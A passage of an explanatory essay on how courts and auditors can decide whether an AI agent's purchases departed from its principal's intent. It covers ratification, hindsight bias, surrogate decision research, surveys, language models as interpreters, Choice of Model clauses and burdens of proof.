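Ratification is a principal's later approval of an unauthorised act, and it gives the act the same effect as if the agent had had authority from the start. A principal can ratify in words or by conduct, most often by keeping the benefit of the deal. As a rule, the principal must know the important facts and must accept the whole transaction or none of it. A user who learns that the agent has bought a non-refundable hotel room can't use the room and then refuse to pay on the grounds that they never wanted it.

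A principal who ratifies a deal normally can no longer complain that the agent exceeded its authority. American law has traditionally made an exception for a principal who had to ratify the deal to protect their own interests. Heyneman paid to attend only after the organisers threatened to bar him, so the payment is weak evidence that he approved of what the agent had done.

The High Court allowed a reasonable time for objecting, without setting a number of days. How long that is will depend mostly on how fast the situation is changing and what others are doing in reliance on the deal. If a hotel allows free cancellation until Friday and the user reads the confirmation on Monday, an objection on Saturday is probably too late. With a non-refundable ticket, a delay does the airline little harm, but a prompt complaint still makes the user more believable.

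Objecting promptly matters even more when prices move. Suppose an agent buys $10,000 of foreign currency without permission. The user sees the purchase on Monday, waits to see how the exchange rate moves, and complains on Friday after it has fallen. Allowing this would let users keep the mistakes that made money and reject only the ones that lost it. A decider should treat the wait as acceptance if the user understood on Monday what the agent had bought.

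### The principal's account after a loss

English and American courts once barred the parties to a civil case from testifying, because they had an interest in the result. The courts dropped that rule in the nineteenth century and now hear and weigh the testimony, though the parties still have that interest. Goodwin warns merchants about buyer's remorse in agent purchases made by credit card. US rules let cardholders dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, so a customer who just dislikes what the agent chose has a reason to claim one of those grounds. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss.

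An honest principal can also be wrong about what they wanted. Once the bill has arrived, they can mistake "I would never have agreed to that" for a memory, even if they had no view beforehand. The decider also hears only from principals whose deals went badly. If the Davos sponsorship had attracted a major investor, Heyneman might have found the money and recommended the agent to his friends.

It helps to ask for details that someone can check, because a general claim such as "I hate overnight stops" is easy to make. If the user adds, "I told my sister in March that I'd turned down a cheaper flight because of one," the decider can call the sister and search a booking site. Statements that hurt the speaker's case also deserve more weight, such as an admission that the user would have accepted the stop to save €200.

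### How a bad result affects the assessor

The decider also knows how things turned out. Because of hindsight bias, people who know that an event happened overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested how this bias affects judgments of negligence. In the study, 76 Stanford students listened to a recording about a city with a new drawbridge. Hiring a winter operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood costing $1 million, so it made sense only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

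One group heard the evidence presented at a planning meeting before any flood, and 24% of them would have hired the operator. The others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial after a flood, and 56.9% found that the city should have hired one. In half of the trials, the judge warned about hindsight and asked the students to think of other ways events could have gone. The warning made little difference, as 56.0% held the city liable with it and 57.7% without it.

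The sample was small, and the students decided alone, without instructions on who had to prove the case. A trial also focuses more on blame than a planning meeting does, which may explain part of the gap. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) is more hopeful about instructions, calling a pre-jury instruction a promising way to reduce hindsight bias.

Outcome bias is slightly different. People rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly, even if they know exactly what the risks were. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this in 1988 by asking 20 students to judge 15 medical decisions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online. Each read about a man with a heart condition who could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of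 patients. Participants learned whether the doctor or the patient had chosen the operation and whether it succeeded, then rated the decision from −3 to 3.

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The differences were between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the students in 1988 saw both outcomes and could remember their earlier ratings, whereas each person in 2023 saw only one outcome. Most of the 2023 participants thought they should take the outcome into account, so its effect on their ratings wasn't simply a mistake. But the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations among those who thought they should ignore it, though with a wide margin of error.

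Participants who read about a failure were also less inclined to think that most people would have chosen the operation. This effect could distort evidence of custom, because a witness who knows that an agent's purchase ended in disaster may sincerely underestimate how many people would have made it.

There are few other replications. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a replication atlas, lists only this one attempt for the 1988 work. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm a related finding about whether chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems. None of these experiments involved an AI agent or had participants judge what a principal had wanted. They are most relevant to whether the agent's reading was reasonable, since an assessor who knows that the principal was furious will probably underestimate the chance that the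 reading was right.

Outcomes aren't worthless as evidence, and *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticises courts for never considering systematically what they can prove. Suppose that one agent product in ten is careless, that careless products make a ruinous purchase in 5% of overnight tasks, and that careful ones do so in 1%. After one ruinous purchase, the chance that the product is careless rises from 10% to

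(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 36%

The bad result is evidence about the product, but it is very weak evidence of what the user wanted when they typed the request.

### Reducing the effect of hindsight

The most reliable evidence is what the principal said before the result was known. A budget spreadsheet, a message to a colleague or a search for "free speaking slots Davos" would be better evidence than an hour of testimony. The next best evidence is the principal's first reaction to what the agent did, particularly if it came before they learned what the deal would cost them. Heyneman's first message that morning could be revealing. If no such evidence exists, the decider can ask whether someone else, such as a business partner, knew of the wish, and question them separately.

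Another remedy is to hide the outcome from the person who judges the agent's reading of its principal's intent. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear about the harm. Hiding the outcome completely would be hard, because jurors know that a trial means something went wrong.

In a dispute about an AI agent, an arbitrator or insurer could more easily hide the outcome from the person assessing the agent's decision. A case handler would cut the log off just before the agent accepted the deal and ask an assessor whether the agent should accept, refuse or ask. The case handler could mix in logs from tasks that went well, so that the assessor couldn't infer a loss from receiving a file. The assessor could also write down the best reason the principal might have had for welcoming the deal. In the studies that had reduced hindsight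 bias, people had to set out reasons for other outcomes, and Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their own instruction failed because it only asked students to imagine those outcomes. Someone else would have to assess the loss, since that requires knowing the outcome.

### Terms implied into contracts

English courts fill gaps in a contract by implying a term if the contract would lack practical coherence without it, or if the term is so obvious that it goes without saying. In the traditional illustration of obviousness, an officious bystander suggests the term during bargaining and both parties impatiently reply, "Oh, of course!" Courts can imply a term even on a point that neither party had considered, so the approach suits cases where an AI agent's principal had no intent on the matter.

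Justice Isaacs filled a gap of this kind in *Spicer*. The Sydney agents earned commission on sales and could lose the agency if they sold less than 10,000 tons of paper a year. He held that the manufacturer had impliedly promised to tell them within a reasonable time if it disapproved of a contract, because it would have been unreasonable to leave the agents unsure whether a sale counted.

If passengers can't make the one-hour connection, an unstated instruction to avoid it should easily pass the bystander's test, since any traveller would immediately agree that the ticket has to be usable. An unstated instruction to avoid the nine-hour stop probably fails. Most people would pay €40 to avoid the stop, but some students wouldn't, and the ticket does get its holder to the conference.

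The comparison with contracts fails because an instruction has only one author. Courts are strict about implying terms so that neither party is held to a bargain it didn't make. An agent's job is to carry out the principal's wishes, and it should recognize many that are neither obvious nor necessary. The user with the nine-hour stop could therefore fail the test for an implied term and still win by showing that the agent knew how they usually travelled. The strict test does apply to the contract between the user and the provider, for example if the user argues that the provider implicitly promised to refund bad bookings.

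### Patients who can no longer speak

Doctors and courts must also reconstruct a patient's wishes when the patient can't communicate. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the usual order of steps. If the patient left written instructions, the surrogate (often the next of kin) follows them. Otherwise, the surrogate makes the decision the patient would have made. If too little is known for that, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient.

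This order deals with unstated intent first and absent intent second, and courts have sometimes refused to treat absent intent as if it were merely unstated. In a 1981 New York case about a man with a profound lifelong mental disability, the court called it unrealistic to ask what he would have chosen if he were competent. Someone deciding an agent dispute could similarly acknowledge that the user had no view about sponsorships, and ask instead what would have been sensible for someone in the user's position.

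The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990). A car accident in 1983 left Nancy Cruzan in a persistent vegetative state, and her parents asked to stop the artificial feeding that kept her alive. The main evidence of her wishes was that, about a year before the accident, she had told a housemate she wouldn't want to live as a "vegetable". Missouri's highest court found this insufficient because the state required clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Constitution allowed Missouri to require that standard, but it did not hold that every state must do so.

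Much of the Court's reasoning in *Cruzan* was that nobody could reverse a wrong decision to stop treatment, whereas new evidence or a medical advance might still correct a wrong decision to continue it. The Court described the higher standard of proof as one for interests more substantial than a loss of money, and a court can correct a mistaken award of money on appeal. *Cruzan* is therefore a poor reason to demand exceptional proof from a user who has lost €40 or even $31,000. Its point about mistakes is more useful for judging the agent, because an agent can usually keep the choice open by waiting instead of buying something non-refundable.

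The Court also noted that the law often excludes spoken evidence of wishes in less serious matters, as when it requires wills to be in writing. LSU Law's *The U.S. Supreme Court’s Ruling* explains that the rule on wills exists because the dead can't contest what others claim they wanted. A living principal can contest such claims, and the other side can question the principal. But a principal who testifies after a loss has a lawsuit in mind, unlike Nancy Cruzan when she spoke to her housemate.

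Medical research also shows how hard it is to predict another person's wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which surrogates were right 68% of the time and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. Researchers get such figures by giving patients and surrogates the same hypothetical scenarios and comparing their answers. Even a high score can be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, and the surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so anyone who always guessed "yes" would have scored 97.5%. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

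A decider who reconstructs a principal's wishes could make the same error by assuming that the principal is typical. The assumption will usually be right, but it fails for people with unusual wishes, who may well be more common among claimants. Evidence about the principal, such as their past bookings, should therefore outweigh evidence about travellers in general.

In *Cruzan*, Justice O'Connor observed that few people leave explicit instructions. A 1988 survey found that 56% had told their family what they wanted if they fell into an irreversible coma, but only 15% had filled out a living will. O'Connor saw value in letting people appoint someone to decide for them. A user who gives an agent an overnight task could similarly name a colleague to answer the agent's questions.

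## Surveys and language models as evidence of meaning

A decider who wants to know how sensible readers would understand an instruction can survey some of them. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz proposed doing this for contracts in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (2017). A court would show the disputed wording to a large representative sample of people and adopt the meaning that most of them chose. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz point out that similar surveys already work in trademark and unfair competition cases.

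Without a survey, the interpretation of a text can depend a lot on who happens to read it. *How To Interpret A Contract?* (Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, 2018) mentions a California appeal panel that read a transit authority's contract differently from the court below and reversed a $93 million judgment. People also tend to overestimate how many others share their reading, a tendency psychologists call false consensus bias. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments suggesting that this bias affects how people interpret legal texts. Both sides in a dispute about an AI agent may therefore sincerely believe that their reading is obvious.

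### Designing the survey

Take the request for the cheapest flight that ended in a nine-hour overnight stop. A survey about that request needs some care:

- Readers should see the exact request and whatever else the agent had when it chose, such as both fares and the calendar entry for the conference. They shouldn't see the angry email the user sent the next day.
- Nobody should tell them which ticket the agent bought or that anyone complained, because knowing the outcome distorts people's judgement.
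- The question should be neutral. "Which ticket would you buy for this person?" is fair if the tickets appear in random order. "Would you make someone sleep in an airport to save €40?" is not.
- The report should give the full spread of answers, including those of readers who chose neither ticket.

Deciding whom to ask is harder. According to the consultancy Analysis Group's summary of the 2018 article, a survey about a consumer contract should use consumers similar to those the contract binds. An instruction is addressed to the agent, so the closest match is people who carry out such requests, such as personal assistants or travel agents. Asking ordinary travellers what they would mean by "cheapest" gives useful evidence of the user's intent, but doesn't directly show how a careful assistant would understand the word.

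A survey can also test other wordings. If a second group reads "the cheapest sensible flight" and nearly everyone picks the direct one, the user could have avoided the dispute by adding "sensible".

### What a 65% majority proves

Suppose 200 suitable readers take part and 130 of them (65%) choose the direct flight, which is what the user says they meant. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.066

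or 6.6 percentage points, so the share among all such readers is probably between 58% and 72%. That range covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't allow for a slanted question or the wrong sample.

The user would win under Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz's majority rule, but they designed it to choose one meaning for a contract. A claim of departure depends on whether a sensible reader could have held the agent's reading. Here 70 of the 200 readers did. Unless there is reason to discount their responses, the survey is good evidence that the agent's reading was reasonable, and the law often excuses a reasonable mistake.

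The same result can also help the user. A request that divides readers two to one is ambiguous, and an agent that should have noticed the ambiguity may have had a duty to ask. The percentages don't show whether readers noticed it, since all 200 could have been certain of their answers or most could have been guessing. So the survey should also include the question "Would you check with this person before buying?" If 150 readers say yes, the user has a strong argument that the agent should have asked, even though a third of the sample would have made the same guess as the agent.

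No particular percentage makes a reading reasonable. If only 3% of readers share the agent's reading, that reading was probably unreasonable, and some of those readers may not have been paying attention. In a recent online experiment on contracts, 34 of 499 participants failed an attention check. At that rate, about 14 people in a sample of 200 would be answering carelessly, which is more than the 6 people who make up 3% of the sample.

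That experiment paid its participants about $12 an hour, so a ten-minute survey of 200 people would cost around $400, plus the fee of an expert to design and defend it. That might be worth paying in the Davos case, but not in a dispute over €40. A language model can answer in seconds for almost nothing, which explains much of its appeal as a substitute.

### Predicting a hidden contract term

Arbel and Hoffman (2026) report the experiment in *Generative Gap Filling*. The two law professors had already argued for using language models to interpret contracts, and critics had replied that nobody could tell whether the models were right. So the professors took real contracts from court files, hid a term that the parties had agreed on, and asked people and models to predict it from the rest. They could then check each answer against the actual term.

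One contract was between a booking agency and a rapper about to tour Europe. The hidden term gave the agency its commission even if the show didn't happen, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Participants read the rest of the contract and a story in which the rapper cancelled after a fall, then chose among four answers on whether the agency could keep its commission. The second contract dealt with a law firm's fee when an injured worker settles without telling the firm. In the third, a tea company told its supplier it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, and later refused to take them.

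Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 465 lay readers were right 55% of the time, the 77 law students did slightly better, and the 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time. Six AI models, each run 20 times, averaged 88.3%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A stricter test added a second question about the details of the hidden term. Roughly 26% of the human participants answered both questions correctly, compared with 54% of the model runs. Random guessing would get both right about 6% of the time.

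The human figures are uncertain. The lawyers' lead over lay readers wasn't statistically significant, and Arbel and Hoffman recruited the lawyers through alumni connections. They also acknowledge that long contracts are demanding reading for an online survey, so people with more time, or a client paying them, could well do better.

The bottle contract is the most instructive for judging a claim that an agent departed from its principal's intent. Lawyers did worse on it than lay readers, and most of those who got it wrong thought the buyer owed money only for signed purchase orders. Arbel and Hoffman call this a sensible guess and probably the normal arrangement in the industry, but these parties had agreed that forecasts counted too. So an experienced reader can be reasonable and still be wrong about what the parties meant. In 84 model runs, the output correctly stated that the buyer had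 to pay but gave the wrong price. In 81 of those runs, the price given was the contract price printed prominently in section 1.

### Altered contracts and a wider set

The models might have relied mostly on what contracts usually say and little on these particular ones. To check, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each contract to favour the other side. In a separate test, they withheld the contract and gave the models only its title, the dispute and the possible answers. They also tested the models on 119 commercial contracts filed with the US securities regulator, nearly all in 2025 or 2026.

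| What the models had to predict | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Hidden terms in the three original contracts | 88% |
| The same, with the contracts rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| The same, with only the contract's title | 68% |
| Hidden terms in 119 recent contracts | 87% |
| Usual terms among the 119 | 93.6% |
| Unusual terms among the 119 | 59.8% |

Without the contract's text, accuracy fell almost to chance on the booking agreement. On the other two contracts, the models did as well or slightly better from the title alone. A good part of the 88% therefore came from knowing how such deals normally work, about two-thirds by Arbel and Hoffman's estimate. They also describe the models as "excessively obstinate" when the rewritten contracts supported the opposite answer.

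The wider set shows the same pattern. The models did best on standard documents such as promissory notes (98%) and worst on clauses that parties tend to negotiate, such as promises to cover each other's losses (61%). All six models missed the same five terms, each of which reversed what the market or the law would normally provide. One of these terms let a licensee transfer its rights to anyone without asking the licensor.

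The overall figure therefore depends on how many unusual terms are in the mix. Judging by the averages, they made up a little under a fifth of the 119. If half of the terms in dispute were unusual, accuracy would drop to about 77%. (A model sorted the terms into usual and unusual, and a lawyer might sort some of them differently.)

Arbel and Hoffman also tested models on 145 contracts, using simple yes-or-no questions about who should win. On the disputes that other models mostly got wrong without the contract, showing a model the text raised its accuracy from 26% to 49%. That is a large improvement, but it is only about as accurate as random guessing.

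### From a negotiated contract to a one-line request

These results are encouraging for commercial contracts, but it is doubtful how far they apply to requests people type to an agent. The clauses of a contract depend on each other, so a reader can often work out a missing one from the rest. For example, the price reflects who bears which risks, and those risks affect the cancellation terms. "Book me the cheapest flight" gives a model little else to work from. Its situation is closer to the test in which it saw only the contract's title, where it did well on ordinary deals and badly on the unusual one.

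A model is therefore likely to treat the user as typical, much as the surrogates did with patients. Arbel and Hoffman are themselves cautious about one-off deals between people who may not use words in the usual way, and would use models there only if the parties had agreed to it.

Their experiment also tested terms that both sides had settled and written down. It provides little evidence about points on which the parties disagreed, though Arbel and Hoffman think such gaps are rarer than scholars have supposed. An instruction has only one author, but that author may have had no intent on the disputed point.

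An agent often has more evidence of what a user wants than a one-line instruction, such as earlier messages, saved preferences or a calendar. Researchers could measure how much this evidence helps by running the same experiment on instructions. They would collect several hundred requests in which users stated a limit, such as "no stops over three hours", hide the limit and test whether people and models could predict it from everything else. The results should be read with some caution, because people mostly state a limit when it isn't obvious, so the hidden limits could be harder to predict than the ones users never state. Arbel and Hoffman discuss the same problem with contracts and can't say in which direction it biases the results.

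### Whether a model gives the same answer twice

One reason critics distrust a chatbot's opinion on what words mean is that it may change when the same question is repeated. Waldon and colleagues describe a test in which Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT 100 times whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". It answered yes 68 times, said 18 times that this could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and said 14 times that it depended on certain conditions.

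Rewording a question can change a language model's answer more than repeating it does. The law professor Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found the models' judgements unreliable, in ways that differed between models. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) also found that subtle changes in the prompt affected the answers, and that even the best models only weakly predicted human readers' judgements.

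Waldon and colleagues are particularly worried about what they call prejudiced prompting. In their tests, small changes of wording could produce opposite answers even when the questions looked neutral. They used one small open model, two phrases and a single random seed, and present the work as a demonstration of a possible risk. In a dispute about an agent, the questions "Did the agent follow the instruction to find the cheapest flight?" and "Is this the ticket the traveller asked for?" both seem fair, but a model could easily answer yes to the first and no to the second.

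Arbel and Hoffman reply that critics should compare models with people, who also vary. They recalculated Choi's results for GPT-4.1, now an old model, to see how often a paraphrase reversed its verdict. Choi had taken all five questions from hard-fought appeals, but the reversal rates differed widely: at most 3% for two of them, between 2% and 9% for a third question, and roughly 30% to 50% for the other two. A decider could run the same test on an instruction. If neutral paraphrases keep reversing the model's verdict, that verdict is weak evidence of what the instruction meant, although the instability may be a sign that the instruction was ambiguous.

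On Choi's questions about ordinary meaning, such as whether a taco is a sandwich, the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points away from the human average, and GPT-4.1's was 19.7 points away. This is a fair defence of using the model instead of a single judge's intuition. It also means that asking the model was about as informative as asking one person, while a survey includes 200.

### Checking a model without an answer key

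Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that even a model that always gave the same answer could be measuring the wrong thing, and that legal meaning has no agreed set of correct answers to check a model against. For example, the lawyer Adam Unikowsky compared decisions by the model Claude with those of the US Supreme Court, and when they differed he was often more persuaded by Claude. He may have been right, but once he preferred Claude's answers, he could no longer use the Court's decisions to test Claude's accuracy.

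Arbel and Hoffman answer this objection with the hidden terms, and for contracts the answer is a good one. The parties wrote those terms, so a prediction of them is either right or wrong. But Grimmelmann and colleagues also argue that each way of questioning a model needs its own validation. Choosing correctly among four possible contract terms doesn't show that a model can tell whether an agent's purchase was reasonable.

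A survey can check a model's prediction of how readers take an instruction, but nothing can confirm its prediction of what the user meant if the user never wrote that down. Someone could survey readers on 100 sample instructions, compare the results with the model's predictions, and use the model in small disputes only if the two were close. The evidence on how close they would be is mixed. *Not ready for the bench* reports weak results. In response, Arbel and Hoffman cite work by Johannes Kruse in which a model accurately simulated the answers of 2,835 people about ordinary meaning.

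### When the assessor resembles the agent

A provider might offer a language model's opinion that the agent interpreted the request sensibly. That opinion is poor evidence if the same model, or a similar one, runs the agent, because whatever led the agent to its interpretation may also have influenced the model giving the opinion.

Using a model from a different company reduces the problem less than one might hope. Across the 119 contracts, the errors of Arbel and Hoffman's six models had an average correlation of 0.54, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always erred together. Suppose the agent and the assessor each misread a share p of requests, and r is the correlation between their errors. When the agent has misread a request, the chance that the assessor misreads it too is

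p + r × (1 − p)

With p = 0.13, roughly the error rate on the 119 contracts, this is 0.13 + 0.54 × 0.87 ≈ 0.60, compared with 0.13 if the errors were unrelated. So in about six cases out of ten, the assessor would also get the meaning wrong, and it would often choose the same wrong one. These figures come from contracts, so they are only a rough guide for instructions.

Agreement among several models can be misleading for the same reason. All six gave the same answer on 89 of the 119 contracts and were right on 87 of those, but nobody had picked the contracts because a model had misread them. A dispute about an agent usually starts with a reading that the user says was wrong, so shared mistakes will be far more common among the cases that reach a decider.

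The opposite result deserves more weight. If the agent's own model is given the same request and context 50 times and nearly always refuses to buy the overnight ticket or asks first, the provider will find it hard to argue that the purchase followed from a natural reading of the request. A decider who wants support for the agent's reading should get it from people, or at least include some people in the panel.

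### How US judges have used chatbots

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has written two concurring opinions that discuss asking chatbots what words mean. A concurring opinion gives a judge's own views and doesn't bind later courts. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an insurance dispute, he asked chatbots what "landscaping" means and whether installing a trampoline counts. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), he asked three models ten times each for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained," a phrase in the federal sentencing guidelines.

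Newsom reported his prompts, and in *Deleon* he opened a new chat for each query. Waldon and colleagues credit him for this but say that nobody could fully reproduce the results, because companies change their chatbots' hidden instructions and the answers are partly random. Newsom was also reassured that the answers matched his own sense of the words, and Grimmelmann and colleagues ask what he would have done if the answers had differed.

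In another case, *Ross*, the majority and the dissent each cited ChatGPT on whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge. In a December 2025 survey cited by Arbel and Hoffman, 61.6% of the federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though not necessarily for interpretation.

None of these three cases was about what one person meant by an instruction, and Arbel and Hoffman think that difference matters. In their view, asking a model what "landscaping" means is much like opening a dictionary, but a judge who privately runs the parties' own contract through a model has in effect ordered an expert report that neither side can question. Arbel and Hoffman would have the judge tell the parties beforehand or appoint a neutral expert.

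When a party offers a model's answer, they would require it to disclose the model, version, prompt, settings and any tools the model could use. The other side could then run its own query. In a dispute about an agent, this works only if both sides have the full context the agent had, which may exist only in the provider's log. Web access also matters because a model with a search tool could find the press reports on the Davos case and its outcome.

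Waldon and colleagues suggest that judges use chatbots to find arguments they may have missed, rather than asking the chatbots directly what a legal text means. That seems sensible here too. For instance, a model might produce the argument that "cheapest" could include the cost of a hotel during the overnight stop, and the decider could check that argument without trusting the model.

### Choice of Model clauses

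If each side can choose a model after the dispute begins, each will look for one that agrees with it. To prevent this, Arbel and Hoffman propose a "Choice of Model" clause, in which the parties specify, when they make the contract, which model to use and how to question it. Under their sample wording, disputes about missing or ambiguous terms go to the named model "in the first instance". Parties could also name a panel of models, but they would need a rule for ties. In the wider set, a panel that required a strict majority returned no answer on eight of the 119 contracts.

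They compare such clauses to contracts that adopt an industry standard or name a dictionary, but accept that some courts might not enforce the clauses. Because models go out of service, they propose that a clause naming a model without a version would cover its successors, and parties who want the original would have to say so.

The clause could change how people write contracts. Both sides could run a draft through the chosen model before signing, see how it would fill each gap, and add a term wherever they disliked the answer. If they added no term, a court might treat their silence as acceptance of the model's prediction. But one side might have disliked the prediction and kept quiet to save the deal, so Arbel and Hoffman would let courts look into how the parties used the model while drafting.

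Grimmelmann and colleagues doubt that it is enough for the parties to name a model and a method. If small details of the question change the answer, the parties must also agree on those details in advance, but many of the details depend on a dispute that hasn't happened yet. Grimmelmann and colleagues ask why the parties wouldn't simply negotiate the disputed point instead.

For a consumer using an AI agent, the clause would most likely appear in the provider's standard terms. The provider would choose the model, perhaps the one that runs the agent, and few users would read the clause. Arbel and Hoffman think models could still be useful for consumer contracts, where the alternative is often a judge's hunch or a survey the consumer can't afford. But a firm that sells an agent has an interest in which model interprets the instructions. A fairer clause would name a model from an unrelated company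 and let the user submit evidence of what they meant.

Testing in advance is also harder with instructions, because a user may type several a day and won't run each one through a second model. The agent could run this check for them. Before buying a non-refundable ticket, it could show an unrelated model the request and the proposed purchase, and check with the user if the two models disagree. This would catch some mistakes before any money is spent, but miss those that both models make.

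A Choice of Model clause would also bind only the people who agreed to it. Heyneman and Tasklet could have named a model to interpret his request, but the Swiss businessman would have had no reason to accept that model's interpretation.

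## Who must prove what, and what happens when records are missing

An auditor or a court can collect the log, the mandate, the user's old messages and a survey of readers, and still not know whether the agent departed from its principal's intent. The auditor can then return Zhao's verdict of "undecidable" and name the missing record, but the court has to rule for one side, and the rules on proof determine which.

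### Two burdens and a standard

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decider to the required standard. A party that fails either duty loses on that point.

Suppose a user claims that she told her agent to avoid Newark. If she offers no evidence, not even her own testimony, a judge can reject the claim before a jury considers it. If she testifies and the provider produces a log with no such instruction, both sides have produced evidence. The burden of persuasion then matters if the jury finds her testimony and the log equally believable.

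The usual standard in US civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. English courts call it the balance of probabilities. "Clear and convincing" evidence, which Missouri required of Nancy Cruzan's family, is a higher standard. Courts don't attach a number to it, but 75% is a common illustration. Some European countries expect more than a preponderance even in ordinary civil cases. A German judge, for example, must be convinced that a fact is true.

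### Who starts with the burden

The claimant normally has to prove the facts the claim depends on. A user who sues the provider for breach of contract must prove the agreement, the departure and the loss.

Who has to prove what depends on who sues. If Heyneman sued Tasklet's maker, he would have to prove what he had asked for. If the Swiss businessman sued Heyneman for the 24,000 francs, the businessman would have to prove that the agent had actual or apparent authority, because whoever relies on an agent's authority generally has to prove it. With no record of the prompt, both claims could fail. Heyneman might keep his money because nobody could show that he had authorised the deal, but if he had already paid, he might not recover the money from Tasklet's maker because he couldn't show that the agent had acted without his authorisation.

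FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, predicts that the party with the better record will usually win disputes over purchases by AI agents. That is plausible when both sides have some evidence. But if the user has to prove that the agent departed from their intent, and the provider holds the only log, the provider may do better with no log than with an unfavorable one. Most exceptions to the starting rule address problems like this.

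### When moving the burden changes the result

Suppose that 30 out of every 100 complaints like the user's turn out to be real departures. The odds before anyone looks at the evidence are 30 to 70. The user then produces a message that people are twice as likely to have written if the agent departed from their intent than if it didn't. The new odds are

30 × 2 : 70 = 60 : 70

so the probability of a departure is 60/130, or about 46%.

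If the evidence shows a 54% probability that there was no departure, the user loses when she has to show that a departure is more likely than not. She still loses if the burden moves to the provider at the same standard, because 54% is enough to meet it. But if the provider has to show a 75% probability of no departure, it falls short and the user wins.

| How likely the evidence is after a departure, compared with no departure | Probability of a departure | User must pass 50% | Provider must pass 50% | Provider must reach 75% |
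|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 18% | Provider wins | Provider wins | Provider wins |
| Equally likely | 30% | Provider wins | Provider wins | User wins |
| Twice as likely | 46% | Provider wins | Provider wins | User wins |
| Three times as likely | 56% | User wins | User wins | User wins |

More generally, if the standard of proof is s, moving the burden from one side to the other changes the result only when the probability lies between 1 − s and s. That range runs from 25% to 75% when the standard is 75%, and shrinks to an exact tie when it is 50%. Reversing the burden therefore helps a user more in a country with a demanding civil standard.

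The table suggests that moving the burden under a 50% standard of proof wouldn't help a user who has no evidence, since the provider could point out that 70% of complaints are unfounded. Courts are reluctant to decide cases on statistics alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said that a bus had forced her off the road, and the defendant was the only company licensed to run buses on that route. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the mathematical chances weren't enough without evidence about the particular bus. By the same reasoning, a provider with the burden of production couldn't rely only on its complaint statistics, and would lose if it had no evidence about this user's task. Moving the burden therefore matters most when evidence is absent or the standard is high.

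### Money the agent held for the principal

The oldest exception covers agents who handle other people's money, who must keep accounts of what they receive and pay out for the principal. Once the principal proves that the agent received money, American courts generally make the agent prove that it spent the money properly, and they tend to resolve doubts against an agent who kept poor records. For example, a landlord who proves that a managing agent collected $10,000 in rent generally doesn't also have to prove where the money went.

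This rule can reach a misread instruction, because showing that a payment was proper means showing that the principal authorised it. Suppose a user loads $500 into a wallet that the provider controls, and the agent spends $120 on the wrong concert. The provider would have to produce the instruction as well as the receipt. (It could still rely on an honest and reasonable misreading as an excuse.)

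The duty belongs to a legal agent, though, and software can't owe it. The user would have to show that the provider itself acted as an agent, which Priceline's customers failed to show about Priceline. The rule also fits poorly when the provider never holds money and its software only triggers a charge on the user's card.

### Payments the customer did not authorise

Under the U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* section, 15 USC 1693g, a bank that wants to hold a customer liable for a disputed electronic transfer from a consumer account must show that the customer authorised it or that the conditions for limited liability apply.

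Benton (2025) explains those limits in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it owes at most $50. A later report can raise that to $500. If the customer hasn't reported an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, liability is unlimited for further transfers that a timely report would have prevented. Customer carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't allow the bank to charge more.

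That last rule covers only unauthorised transfers, so it may not help someone who trusted an agent too much. The regulation's definition of an unauthorised transfer, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or password, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Wipfli's *Regulation E consumer liability*, a guide for banks, says the customer is fully liable when such a person exceeds their authority. For example, a father who lends his daughter a debit card for groceries must also pay for any trainers she buys with it.

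Goodwin reads the rules the same way for AI agents, so a bank could meet its burden by proving that the customer gave the agent the card details, even if the agent misread the request. The user has some replies:

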